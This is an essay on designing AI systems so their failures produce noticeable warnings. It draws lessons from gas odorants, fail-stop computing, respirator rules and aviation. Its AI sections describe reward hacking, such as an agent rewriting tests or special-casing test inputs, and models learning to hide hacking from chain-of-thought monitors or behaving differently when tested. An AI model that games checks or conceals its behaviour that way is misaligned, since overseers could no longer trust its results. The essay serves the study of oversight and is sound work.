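# Engineering AI failures to be conspicuous rather than silent

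## What are silent and conspicuous failures?

Natural gas has almost no smell, so gas companies add a strong-smelling odorant that lets anyone near a leak notice it before enough gas has collected to explode. AI systems can also fail without anyone noticing at the time. A system can return a wrong answer, or do something its developers never intended, while everything its users see looks fine. Engineering AI failures to be conspicuous means building systems so that such failures produce a sign that people can't easily miss and the system can't easily lose or suppress.

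American rules on the smell of gas go back to a 1937 school explosion in New London, a town in the oilfields of east Texas. That January, the school board stopped buying gas from a utility to save about $250 a month. Two bus drivers, a janitor and a welder connected the school to a pipeline carrying leftover gas from a nearby plant (Crump, 2024, *When Natural Gas Had No Smell*). On March 18, gas leaked into the closed crawlspace under the main floor. Shortly after 3 p.m., a teacher in the basement workshop switched on an electric sander, and a spark ignited the gas. About 295 people died, though sources differ. Parker (1937), in *Explosion In School Building At New London, Tex., March 18, 1937*, counted 280 pupils and 14 teachers. The marker text in the Texas Historical Commission's *New London School Explosion* (1989) gives a final toll of 311, including people who died later of their injuries.

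There had been some vague signs of trouble. Pupils and teachers had complained of headaches all week, and the superintendent and several board members met that same day to look for the cause. That morning, a janitor searching the crawlspace lit a match to see better. It caused no explosion, either because the leak had not started yet or because the gas had not reached the concentration at which it explodes, which a laboratory later put at between about 4 and 13 percent in air. The leftover gas may have had a faint smell, but Crump thinks it would have been nearly impossible to notice in a town where the air always smelled of petroleum.

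The Texas legislature responded within months. According to *Gas Utilities and Pipeline Safety*, a history of the state's gas regulation, House Bill 1017 gave the Railroad Commission of Texas the power to make rules on odorization, and the Commission began enforcing them on July 27, 1937. Texas was the first state to pass such a law, according to Brown's *Texas Tragedies That Inspired Innovation* (2024). Dunn's *Fuel Gas Odorization* (2016) traces the practice to the 1880s, and many utilities were already adding a smell voluntarily when the law passed.

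The leak at New London was a *silent failure*, a failure whose output or behavior looks normal to the people relying on the system. A *conspicuous failure* produces a signal that the system's overseers notice in time to act. Both definitions depend on what people notice. If the headaches came from the gas, the leak left evidence, but it was still silent because nobody could tell what the headaches meant. An explosion does not make a leak conspicuous in this sense, because it gives the people in the building no time to act.

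For the added smell to turn a silent leak into a conspicuous one, it has to do five things.

1. It has to travel with the gas. The school had 96 connections between the main gas line and its heaters and burners, and investigators never found out what caused the leak. A detector beside one joint would have covered that joint. An odorant goes wherever the gas goes, at least until something strips it out, a problem that engineers call odor fade.
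2. It has to appear before the danger point. US federal rules require that a person with a normal sense of smell can detect gas at one-fifth of the lowest concentration that explodes. For the New London gas that would be about 0.8 percent.
3. It has to reach people who have no instruments. Investigators did bring detectors to New London, and drilled more than 70 holes in the ground to look for gas, but that was after the explosion.
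4. People have to recognize it. A smell of petroleum meant nothing in New London, and a headache can mean almost anything.
5. It has to prompt the right action. Someone who notices a strange smell and strikes a match to investigate is worse off than someone who noticed nothing and went home. When the US Bureau of Mines compared possible warning agents in 1931, among them eye irritants and substances that cause sneezing, it picked ethyl mercaptan, according to Dunn, as the most effective at getting people to complain of leaks.

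These requirements are the test for every AI method discussed below. For AI, the misbehavior corresponds to the gas, and the people who rely on or oversee the system correspond to the people in the building. A warning can go wrong by not signaling a failure (a *miss*) or by signaling when there is no failure (a *false alarm*). False alarms can do more harm than they seem to, because people who get too many of them stop responding, even to correct warnings.

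### The fail-stop processor

Computer engineers worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) proposed building reliable systems out of processors that halt automatically in response to any internal failure, before its effects become visible. Engineers call this design *fail-stop*.

Engineers want a faulty processor to stop because it could do anything if it kept running. It can produce wrong outputs or destroy critical information, and other processors may act on what it sends them. Engineers can plan for a dead component by having another one take over its work. A component that is running but wrong is much harder to plan for, because the rest of the system has no signal to stop relying on it. Amazon traced an eight-hour outage of its S3 storage service in July 2008 to a handful of messages with a single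 corrupted bit.

A year after the original proposal, Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* listed what a fail-stop processor must guarantee. It halts instead of passing on an erroneous result, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its memory survives the failure so that another processor can resume the task where it stopped.

Schneider then showed how to approximate such a processor with ordinary, fallible ones. To survive one fault, designers run the same program on two separate processors and keep copies of the shared memory on three more. Before writing a result to shared memory, the memory processors check that both copies of the program have sent the same request. If the requests differ, the memory processors signal both copies to halt and set a marker, readable by every other processor, that records the failure. They don't need to determine which copy was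 wrong. In general, *k* + 1 copies of the program and 2*k* + 1 copies of the memory protect against up to *k* faults.

If more than *k* faults occur, none of the guarantees hold, because every copy of the program might fail and request the same wrong result. Schneider argued that no finite amount of hardware can remove this limit, because enough faults would disable the error detection. He also conceded that most real processors do not approximate the ideal well.

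Comparing copies works only if correct copies give identical results and the copies fail independently. AI systems don't readily meet either condition. Two good answers to an open question will rarely match word for word, and two copies of one AI model are liable to make the same mistake because they had the same training. Developers can therefore adopt the aim of fail-stop design more easily than its method of comparing copies.

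### Models, agents and rewards

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's *weights*, and they come from training rather than being written by hand. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the model's performance improves over many examples.

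This way of building software makes silent failure the default. When a conventional program meets an input it can't handle, it often stops with an error message because a programmer foresaw the case and wrote a check for it. But a language model will compute a continuation for practically any text, and it produces false statements by the same calculation and in the same fluent prose as true ones. The safety report lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may not notice anything wrong with any of them.

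An *AI agent* is a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight. In a common design, a language model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. Other software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next command. A single request can start a long series of these steps. According to the safety report, agents carry a higher risk because people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm.

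After a model has learned from large collections of text, developers usually train it further on particular tasks. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each attempt. Researchers call this score the *reward*. Developers use it to adjust the model's weights so that whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts becomes more likely in future. The word "reward" is a little misleading, since the model doesn't receive anything it could enjoy.

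A grader can only score what it can measure. Suppose an attempt at a task earns a reward *R* and is worth *V* to the people who set the task. Training raises the average *R*, but it raises *V* only to the extent that *V* rises with *R*. In *reward hacking*, the model earns a high score without doing the intended task. For example, developers might ask an agent to repair a faulty program and set *R* to the share of tests that the program passes afterwards. The agent can repair the program, but it can also rewrite the tests so that they always pass, or add a few lines of code that recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers. All three attempts get full marks, but only the repair has any value. A developer who sees only the test results can't tell which one the agent made.

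Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they give a final answer, which has improved their results in mathematics, coding and science. People can read this reasoning, so it is an obvious place to look for a warning. An agent about to rewrite the tests may first write that it plans to, and an observer who reads the plan could step in before the agent acts.

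### Degraded and misaligned behavior

When designing a warning, the most important distinction among the causes of AI failures is between degraded and misaligned behavior. *Degraded behavior* is performance that has fallen below its normal level because of faults, unfamiliar inputs or changes in the system. *Misaligned behavior* pursues something other than what the developers or users intended. Reward hacking, for example, is misaligned even when the model is working perfectly in a technical sense.

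A well-documented case of degradation occurred in Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent. In March 2026, Anthropic changed it to save time and money when users returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the agent kept executing tasks, but increasingly without any record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

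The faulty change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of testing, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so the staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic also made two other changes that lowered quality, one about three weeks before the bug appeared and one a few days after fixing it. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and at first the company could hardly tell the complaints from ordinary user feedback. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug. Customers who knew what good work looked like noticed the decline, and Anthropic credits those who sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes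 possible.

Anthropic had run into a similar problem in 2025. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed an earlier decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Better models may therefore not make the problem go away, because a model that works around a fault also hides it as a side effect.

The systems in these cases had no motive to hide anything, but a misaligned system may have one. Training can create a motive in a loose sense. If a grader marks down every shortcut it detects, undetected shortcuts score better, so training makes them more common whether or not anything inside the model resembles an intention. A more capable model might also work out that its developers would stop it if they saw what it was doing, which would be closer to a motive in the everyday sense.

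Degraded and misaligned behavior can look identical from the outside. An agent that reports an unfinished task as finished may have lost track of its work, or it may have learned that such reports earn high scores. In either case an engineer has to add a missing signal of the failure, but if the behavior is misaligned, the signal also has to withstand pressure to remove it.

The comparison with gas is weakest here. Methane doesn't become harder to smell because people have learned to watch for its odorant, but a trained model's failures can become harder to detect because developers watch for them. Suppose developers find that a certain phrase in the chain of thought reliably accompanies reward hacking, and they penalize the model in training whenever the phrase appears. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer hacking or by continuing to hack and leaving out the phrase. The training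 algorithm uses only the score, and avoiding the penalty has the same effect on the score in both cases.

Testing AI is less informative for the same reason. Gas that smells in a laboratory will also smell in a kitchen, because its smell doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use (*evaluation awareness*), and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. A warning that appeared in every test might also fail to appear in real use.

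Adaptation can also be useful. Methane is odorless, so gas companies have to add an odorant to make leaks noticeable, whereas developers can train a model itself to express doubt or report its own shortcuts. But such a warning depends on the same weights as the behavior it should reveal, and further training can change both.

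## When can a natural or added warning be relied on?

*Odorization of gas* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 49, section 192.625) requires gas in distribution lines to be "readily detectable" by a person with a normal sense of smell at one-fifth of its *lower explosive limit*, the lowest concentration in air at which it can explode. For methane, the main component of natural gas, that limit is about 5 percent, so people must be able to smell the gas at about 1 percent.

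People can act while the gas concentration rises from 1 to 5 percent. Suppose gas leaks at half a cubic meter an hour into a closed room of 50 cubic meters and mixes evenly with the air. The gas reaches 1 percent after about one hour and 5 percent after about five, which leaves four hours to notice the smell and get out. If the leak is ten times faster, people have 24 minutes. They may have less if the gas collects in one part of the room.

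The odorant must not harm people, materials or pipes, its combustion products must not be toxic or corrosive, and it must not dissolve in water beyond 2.5 parts in 100. The equipment that adds it has to keep the level fairly steady. The rule exempts many long-distance lines outside built-up areas, and some lines to factories where an odorant would spoil the product or weaken a catalyst.

To test compliance, operators periodically sample their gas with an instrument that finds the percentage of gas in air at which the smell becomes readily detectable. The instrument typically blends gas into a stream of air while a technician sniffs the mixture. Operators of master meter systems, such as landlords who buy gas through one meter and pipe it to tenants, can use a simpler method. They can get written confirmation of the odorant level from their supplier and do "sniff" tests at the far ends of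 the system, because gas that left the supplier with enough odorant may have lost some by the last building.

A technician who sniffs a sample expects a smell, though, while most people near a leak do not. How much this matters depends on how far below the dangerous concentration the smell becomes detectable, and on how much stronger it has to be before a distracted person notices it.

### Comparing smells with exposure limits

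Gas companies can choose a strong odorant and decide how much of it to add. Workers who handle other chemicals have only the smell that each chemical happens to have. In 1983, Amoore and Hautala, in *Odor as an Aid to Chemical Safety*, worked out how much protection those natural smells give for 214 industrial chemicals. For each one they calculated an *odor safety factor*:

odor safety factor = exposure limit ÷ odor threshold

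The odor threshold in this formula is the average concentration at which attentive people can just detect the smell. The exposure limit is the average concentration that, according to a US association of industrial hygienists, nearly all workers can breathe for 8 hours a day and 40 hours a week without harm. A typical attentive person can smell a chemical with a factor of 100 at a hundredth of its limit, but can't smell one with a factor of 0.01 until the air contains 100 times the limit.

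Amoore and Hautala sorted the chemicals into five classes by the share of people who would notice the smell at the exposure limit.

| Class | Odor safety factor | Who notices the smell at the exposure limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 550 | More than 90% of distracted people | Hydrogen sulfide (1,200), ethyl mercaptan (650) |
| B | 26 to 550 | 50–90% of distracted people | Toluene (34) |
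| C | 1 to 26 | At least half of attentive people, but under half of distracted people | Ammonia (4.8) |
| D | 0.18 to 1 | 10–50% of attentive people | Benzene (0.85) |
| E | Below 0.18 | Under 10% of attentive people | Methyl isocyanate (0.0094), carbon monoxide (0.0005) |

Ethyl mercaptan, the gas odorant that the Bureau of Mines favored in 1931, had an exposure limit of 0.5 parts per million (ppm), about 650 times its odor threshold of 0.00076 ppm. Hydrogen sulfide, which smells of rotten eggs, had a limit of 10 ppm, about 1,200 times its odor threshold of 0.0081 ppm, but at high concentrations it disables the sense of smell.

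At the other end of the scale, carbon monoxide had a limit of 50 ppm and an odor threshold of 100,000 ppm, which is a tenth of the air and far more than it takes to kill someone. Methyl isocyanate, which escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people, had a limit of 0.02 ppm and a threshold of 2.1 ppm, so a typical person can't smell it until it reaches about 100 times the limit. Amoore and Hautala suggested that companies might add class A or B chemicals to class D or E ones as warning odorants, much as gas companies add odorants to methane.

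A higher factor isn't always better. Sec-amyl acetate, a solvent, has a factor of 61,000, so a worker can learn almost nothing from its smell about whether the air is dangerous. Smells can also alarm people who are in no danger. Gaffney and Paustenbach (2007), in *A Proposed Approach for Setting Occupational Exposure Limits for Sensory Irritants*, describe an experiment in which researchers exposed two groups to the same concentration of the same odor but told them different stories about it. The group with a negative impression of the odor reported more irritation and significantly more health effects. They also describe an electronics worker who had once breathed too much phosphine, a toxic gas. She was physically healthy afterwards, but eventually quit because the smell alone brought on symptoms. A strong odorant suits household gas better, because a kitchen shouldn't contain any unburned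 gas and even a faint smell means something is wrong.

The odor safety factors are also less exact than they look, because published thresholds for the same chemical vary widely. For n-butyl alcohol, the chemical with the most data, the highest of 29 thresholds from 26 principal authors was more than 1,000 times the lowest. No two came from exactly the same method, and the samples differed in purity and the subjects in sensitivity.

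Averaging helps when a chemical has many measured thresholds. Amoore and Hautala put the mean odor threshold for n-butyl alcohol at 0.835 ppm, with a 68 percent chance that the true value lay between 0.58 and 1.20. But 62 of the 214 chemicals had only one usable threshold, and for those they suggested assuming a typical error of a factor of seven either way. If such a chemical has a calculated odor safety factor of 1, its real factor could easily be anywhere from 0.14 to 7, which covers all of class D and parts of classes C and E.

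### Distracted and sleeping people

Amoore and Hautala took their figures for distracted people from an earlier US government study of gas odorants. Its researchers drove a mobile laboratory unannounced to shopping centers and recruited volunteers. In the hardest version of the test, they said nothing about smells and asked each volunteer to read print in dim light and judge the temperature of the room.

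Half of these volunteers noticed ethyl mercaptan at 4.8 parts per billion. Among people who knew they were taking a smell test, the figure was 0.17 parts per billion, 28 times lower. For thiophane, another gas odorant, the ratio was about 24. Amoore and Hautala combined the two ratios into a rule of thumb that half of distracted people notice a smell at 26 times the normal threshold. They thought this was probably optimistic for other chemicals, because most people already know that the smell of gas means danger.

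If a company added just enough odorant for half of attentive people to detect the gas at 1 percent, half of distracted people would notice it only at 26 percent, long after the air had become explosive. For half of distracted people to notice it at 1 percent, attentive people would have to be able to detect it at about 0.04 percent. The gas rule's safety margin therefore depends heavily on how strong a smell must be to count as "readily" detectable, and the regulation gives no figure for that.

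Sleeping people are much harder to warn. Amoore and Hautala estimated from Bureau of Mines experiments published in 1931 that waking half of soundly sleeping people takes about 20,000 times the normal threshold. The estimate is rough, since each data point came from only three to eight sleepers, but it is so high that precision hardly matters. To wake half of all sleepers before methane reached 5 percent, a company would need to make the gas detectable to an attentive person at 0.00025 percent.

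Irritating vapors were far better at waking sleepers. Crotonaldehyde woke half of them at 27 times its odor threshold, and allyl alcohol did so at only three times its threshold. Irritation is carried by a different nerve from smell, and Amoore and Hautala expected distracted people to notice it too. But irritants can injure people, which a gas odorant isn't allowed to do.

### Can workers smell a spent cartridge?

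American regulators had to decide how far to trust smell when they wrote rules for *respirators*, the masks that workers wear against harmful dusts, gases and vapors. An air-purifying respirator draws air through a cartridge, typically filled with activated charcoal. The charcoal stops nearly all of the vapor until the cartridge fills up, and then vapor starts to come through, which is called *breakthrough*. A spent cartridge can look and feel like a fresh one, so without a warning it fails silently.

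NIOSH (2004), the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which certifies respirators and advises on their use, lists three ways to find out that a cartridge needs replacing:

- The wearer can smell or taste the vapor, or feel it as irritation. Regulators call these a chemical's *warning properties*.
- An *end-of-service-life indicator* on the respirator can signal that the cartridge is nearly used up.
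- The employer can set a *change schedule* and replace every cartridge well before breakthrough, whether or not anyone has noticed anything. (Developers can check AI systems on a schedule for the same reason.)

Experts had early doubts about relying on smell as a warning. *Warning properties in respirator selection* (1975), a report for NIOSH by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, called reliance on warning properties undesirable and urged the development of effective indicators. NIOSH (1987) still accepted smell in its guide to choosing respirators, but wanted employers to check that each prospective wearer could smell the chemical below its exposure limit.

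The binding rules come from another agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to OSHA's *Respiratory Protection* (1998), the agency's original 1994 proposal still relied on smell. A chemical would have had adequate warning properties if people could detect it at no more than three times the hazardous exposure level. Employers could then have used air-purifying respirators against it without further conditions.

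Amoore and Hautala's figures show how weak that standard was. A chemical that people can just detect at three times the limit has an odor safety factor of about 0.33, which puts it in class D. If distraction raises the threshold 26-fold, half of distracted workers wouldn't notice the chemical until it reached 78 times the limit. Only 2 percent of OSHA's workplace measurements exceeded 10 times the limit, and the air inside a mask is normally no worse than the air outside it, so a typical distracted worker would almost never get the warning.

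Many of the companies, unions and other groups that commented on the proposal objected to its reliance on smell. They argued that people's sense of smell varies too much, that there was no good way to identify workers who couldn't smell a chemical, and that the rule would leave some workers overexposed. OSHA cited a NIOSH estimate that 95 percent of people have an odor threshold between one-sixteenth of the average and 16 times the average, so a person at the top of that range needs 256 times as much of a chemical to smell it as a person at the bottom. OSHA also quoted Amoore and Hautala's warning that workers who spend a long time around a strong odor can lose their sensitivity to it for two weeks or more.

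Employers also objected, but few of them argued that workers could rely on smell. Occidental Chemical said the proposed smell requirement was too strict because it would have stopped companies from using air-purifying respirators against benzene above 3 ppm, which the company believed industry had been doing effectively for 10 years. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, feared that the proposal would force workers to use respirators with their own air supply even against dust and fumes. A pipefitter would then have to drag another line around a construction site, along with power cords and fall-protection gear.

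### Replacing smell with schedules

OSHA's final rule, issued in January 1998, no longer let employers rely on smell alone. They had to use an end-of-service-life indicator if a suitable one existed, or otherwise a change schedule based on reliable information about how long the cartridges last. If they couldn't get that information, they had to provide respirators that supply clean air from a separate source.

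A representative of Mine Safety Appliances, a respirator manufacturer, testified that an indicator removes guesswork and that schedules leave room for human error. NIOSH approved an indicator only if its manufacturer showed that it gave a reliable signal by the time the cartridge had used up 90 percent of its life, at high and low temperatures, humidities and concentrations, and supplied data on interference from other industrial chemicals. But NIOSH had approved only five indicators, each for a specific contaminant, so most employers would have to depend on schedules.

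The strongest argument against OSHA's decision was that nobody knew enough to write good schedules. A cartridge's life depends on the chemical, its concentration, the temperature, the humidity, other vapors in the air and how hard the wearer breathes. Researchers had published breakthrough tests for only a few dozen common chemicals. NIOSH's certification tests were little help because they checked only that a cartridge lasted a minimum time, usually 25 to 50 minutes. For organic vapors, the test used carbon tetrachloride, and the results can't be used to predict how a cartridge will handle other chemicals.

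OSHA's 1994 proposal would have required employers who relied on replacement schedules to change cartridges before 80 percent of their useful life had passed. OSHA dropped the figure after commenters said employers didn't have the data to work out when that was. The final rule instead let employers use recommendations from respirator and chemical suppliers, as long as these were reliable. OSHA advised employers to plan for the worst conditions in their workplace and add a safety margin. It cited as a model an Environmental Protection Agency protocol that calls for tests at three concentrations and two humidity levels, with the schedule set at 60 percent of the measured life, so a cartridge that lasted 10 hours in the test would be replaced after 6.

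The steel industry challenged the rule in court, arguing that the shortage of data would push employers toward respirators with their own air supply, which are bulky and might cause accidents. OSHA replied that the new rule in some ways allowed wider use of air-purifying respirators, because a reliable schedule made them acceptable even against chemicals with no smell. Chief Judge Anderson (1999), in *American Iron and Steel Institute v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, sided with OSHA and noted a consensus among commenters that odor and irritation thresholds are inherently unreliable. The court decided only whether substantial evidence supported OSHA's choice, so its ruling does not show that schedules work well.

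The next day, August 4, 1999, NIOSH changed its own policy and recommended against relying on warning properties, partly because an employer who followed its old advice would have been breaking OSHA's rule. NIOSH also admitted that it didn't know of any employer who had tried its 1987 safeguard, screening workers for their ability to smell a chemical, or of any established procedure for doing so.

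NIOSH didn't think screening workers' sense of smell would have solved the problem. A worker who passes the test may later have a cold that dulls their sense of smell. Long exposure to low concentrations can shift a person's odor threshold, a busy workplace can distract people from a smell they would otherwise recognize, and the test itself can be wrong.

In the same policy statement, NIOSH endorsed a test that relies on the wearer's sense of taste to check whether a mask fits. The tester sprays a sweet mist of saccharin around the wearer's head and asks whether the wearer can taste it. Before the test, the tester confirms that the wearer can taste saccharin at the required concentration, and the wearer knows to look out for the taste. A worker whose cartridge runs out in the middle of a job usually has not been tested for the ability to detect the contaminant and is not looking out for it.

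NIOSH acknowledged that nobody had developed and validated a standard way to set change schedules, and that some employers might follow bad ones and expose their workers to too much vapor for years. It still endorsed schedules because it believed their uncertainties were a smaller public health problem than continued reliance on smell. This was a judgment, since NIOSH gave no count of injuries under either system. It seems reasonable, because researchers can improve a schedule with better tests but can't do much about the colds and distraction that can keep workers from noticing a smell.

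These problems with smell don't fully apply to household gas. A gas company chooses the odorant and controls the dose, while a respirator wearer has to rely on whatever smell the chemical has. More people are also usually around to notice a gas leak, whereas detecting a spent cartridge depends on the wearer alone. If four people in a building each have an even chance of noticing a smell, independently of one another, at least one will notice it about 94 percent of the time.

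### What smell is still good for

Regulators still treated smells as a warning. OSHA noted that if employees report smelling vapor through their respirators, the employer should probably change the cartridges more often. *Information and Restrictions*, a chapter of NIOSH's 2004 guide to choosing respirators, advises employers not to use odor to decide when to replace cartridges, but to train workers to leave the contaminated area whenever they smell the chemical or feel irritation. If that happens before a scheduled change, the person in charge of the respirator program should reassess the schedule, the concentration in the air and the other working conditions.

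Smelling vapor is a reason to leave, but smelling nothing doesn't prove that the air is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of the cartridges in use are spent, and that wearers smell vapor through half of the spent cartridges and think they smell it through 1 percent of the good ones. When a wearer reports a smell, the chance that the cartridge is spent rises from 10 percent to about 85 percent, so it makes sense to get out. When a wearer smells nothing, the chance falls only to about 5 percent.

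## Why have engineered warnings failed?

A gas warning works only if the odorant stays in the gas until it reaches a room, someone there smells it, and that person and the gas company respond correctly. Since 2018, American accident investigators have found failures at each of these steps. In some cases the gas had met the federal odorization rule while it was still in the pipe.

### How gas loses its smell

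Odor fade, the loss of the odorant from the gas, can happen in a tank or pipe before a leak, or in the ground afterwards.

Rust is one cause. Anderson and Petersen (2012), in *Forensic Engineering Investigation of an LP-Gas Installation*, explain that ethyl mercaptan, the usual odorant in propane, reacts with rust on the walls of a damp steel tank:

2 C₂H₅SH + 3 Fe₂O₃ → C₂H₅SSC₂H₅ + H₂O + 2 Fe₃O₄

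The rust oxidizes the mercaptan, joining its molecules in pairs to form diethyl disulfide. The disulfide has a weaker smell than the mercaptan, though Anderson and Petersen describe it as odorless. Either way, the propane loses much of its warning.

The energy balance of the reaction shows that it can happen but not how fast. For the speed, Anderson and Petersen used measurements from a rusted 25-gallon tank, where the odorant declined in the same way as a radioactive isotope:

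*C* = *C*₀ e^(−0.1*t*)

Here *C*₀ is the starting concentration and *C* is what remains after *t* days. The tank lost half its odorant in 7 days and four-fifths of it in 16. If a supplier had added just enough odorant for people to smell the gas at one-fifth of its lower explosive limit, then after 16 days in that tank, people would not smell a leak until the gas was concentrated enough to explode. Doubling the dose would delay this by only 7 days. Other tanks have different constants, and a rusty surface reacts less after long contact with odorant.

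New steel takes up odorant too. The CDC's *Captain Killed and Six Firefighters Injured at a Propane Explosion* (2022), a NIOSH investigation, explains that odorant sticks to the inside of new pipes and tanks until the surface is saturated. The effect is strongest in large steel pipes and storage tanks but also occurs in small plastic lines. Installers can prevent it by "pickling" a new system, which means soaking its surfaces with odorant before use. Drywall and plywood also take up odorant.

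Odorant loss is most dangerous underground. When gas escapes from a buried pipe, soil and concrete can strip out the odorant while the gas keeps moving, sometimes into a building. People are also least likely to see or hear these leaks.

Adding more odorant doesn't reliably solve this. Anderson and Petersen describe a house that exploded in October 2006, the day after, or possibly the same day, landscapers set a fence post that pierced a buried propane line about 15 feet away. The landscapers worked on without noticing a leak, and the explosion killed the only person at home. Propane from the tank contained about eight times the recommended amount of odorant, which evaporates more slowly than propane and builds up over repeated fillings. No one in the 5½-year lawsuit disputed that the soil had removed the smell, though it was never proved.

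### Leaks that nobody smelled

On September 10, 2019, a company installed four protective posts in the parking lot of a new office building in Maine without asking anyone to mark the buried pipes. One of the posts cut the propane line. Two days later the building had no hot water. The maintenance supervisor told the propane company that the tank was empty, and the company delivered another 392 gallons without pressure-testing the system. By the morning of September 16, the tank was empty again. Almost 700 gallons had leaked into the ground in six days, according to the CDC, and no employee had smelled it.

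A maintenance worker raised the alarm after feeling lightheaded while carrying tables into the basement. The supervisor evacuated about a dozen people and called the fire chief. A firefighter's gas detector registered nothing near the tank, around the posts or on the ground floor. It read 10 percent of the lower explosive limit at the top of the basement stairs and 100 percent at the bottom, but the firefighter never smelled the odorant. Less than a minute later the building exploded, killing a fire captain and injuring six other firefighters and the supervisor.

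NIOSH's *Odor Fade in Natural Gas and Propane* (2021) advises firefighters to use gas detectors rather than rely on smell. That advice might not have saved the captain. The crew had a detector, but several people were already inside a building full of propane by the time it gave a reading.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American pipeline accidents, has found the same loss of smell in natural gas. *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Explosion* (NTSB, 2021) describes how gas destroyed three homes in Dallas on three consecutive days in February 2018. The third explosion killed a 12-year-old girl. The utility, Atmos Energy, had odorized its gas as the rules required, but the NTSB found that no resident of the affected homes had smelled it.

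The destruction of two houses in the first two days was a very conspicuous signal and should have been warning enough, but the people in charge still didn't understand what was wrong. After the second house was destroyed, Atmos searched the area and found 13 leaks that were hazardous or probably would be, but none of its employees questioned whether the pipe system as a whole was safe. Neither the company nor the fire department's investigators worked out what had caused the first two incidents.

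A family in South Jordan, Utah, had several subtler signs of a gas leak in November 2024. The NTSB's *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas–Fueled Home Explosion and Fatality* (2026) reports that the residents told the fire marshal some of them had felt dizzy and had headaches and flu-like symptoms. They also said the water heater in the basement wasn't working properly on November 3, and they couldn't relight its pilot light on November 5. That evening one of them lit a candle, saw an unusually high flame and quickly put it out. The next afternoon the house exploded, killing one person.

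The gas had come from a cracked plastic main about 150 feet away and had lost its odorant in the soil. Investigators later tested the gas in the utility's pipes and found an acceptable amount of odorant. The NTSB could not date the leak exactly, but concluded that gas may have been in the house for at least three days.

Each clue had an ordinary explanation. People get the flu in November, and water heaters break. The residents told the fire marshal that they knew what gas smelled like and had not smelled any. This knowledge may even have misled them, because people who expect gas to smell have a reason to rule it out when they smell nothing, a reason that people in New London did not have in 1937.

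### Who can smell the odorant?

If the odorant does reach the room, the person there may not be able to smell it, especially if they are old. Researchers compared 21 people aged 18 to 25 with 21 people aged 70 to 85, and found that the older group needed on average ten times as much ethyl mercaptan to detect it. The smell also seemed weaker to them at every concentration above that. Seven of the older people missed the odorant at or above the level that marks the limit for acceptable amounts of propane, and three of them still missed it at a level where the propane could have exploded.

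The same researchers then diluted commercial propane to one-fifth of its lower explosive limit, the concentration at which the safety standard requires that people be able to smell it. Of 110 people over 60, 50 couldn't reliably detect it, and neither could six of 52 people under 40. The standard requires only that a person with a normal sense of smell be able to detect the gas, so a supplier can comply with it and still leave almost half of older customers without a warning.

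These people also knew they were taking a smell test, and distraction raises the threshold about 26-fold. If the effects of age and distraction multiply, which nobody tested in these studies, a typical distracted 75-year-old would need about 260 times as much odorant as an attentive 20-year-old.

Sleep is an even bigger obstacle, as the Bureau of Mines experiments suggested. Carskadon and Herz, in *Minimal Olfactory Perception During Sleep* (2004), later tested a handful of young adults in a sleep laboratory. People in deep sleep didn't respond to smells they had easily noticed while awake, and sound woke them much more reliably.

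A person who does smell the gas at first may stop noticing it after exposure, which is called *odor fatigue*. In the same way, people often don't seem to notice strong cooking or pet smells in their own homes. Odor fatigue is a particular problem for slow leaks, because the people who have been in the room the longest are the least likely to smell the gas.

### Warnings that stop when the danger grows

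Hydrogen sulfide shows that a strong smell can mislead. It is in the best class in Amoore and Hautala's table, but at around 100 ppm, ten times its exposure limit, it deadens the sense of smell within minutes. At several hundred ppm it can kill. A worker who smells rotten eggs and then stops smelling them may think the gas has cleared when its concentration has risen.

The odor safety factor can't reveal this problem because it doesn't measure what happens above the exposure limit. To know whether a warning will keep working, a designer has to test it across the whole range of conditions, including the worst.

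Instruments can fail in the same way. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A synthetic voice repeated "stall" for 54 seconds, then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

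The stall warning depended on small vanes that measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. The vanes need enough airflow to give a meaningful reading, so the software rejected their readings and turned off the warning whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. This rule prevented false alarms, and an airliner never gets that slow in normal flight. But the stall became so extreme that the measured speed did fall below 60 knots, which meant that pulling the nose up could silence the warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

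The cut-off can't fully explain the crash, because the warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds before it stopped and neither pilot mentioned it. Still, the BEA recommended that regulators review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

It was reasonable for the software to reject unreliable readings from the vanes. The mistake was to use silence for both "no stall" and "no valid reading." A separate message that the stall warning was no longer working would have let the crew tell the two apart. Similarly, silence from a monitor on an AI system means very little if the monitor also goes silent when it can no longer observe the system properly.

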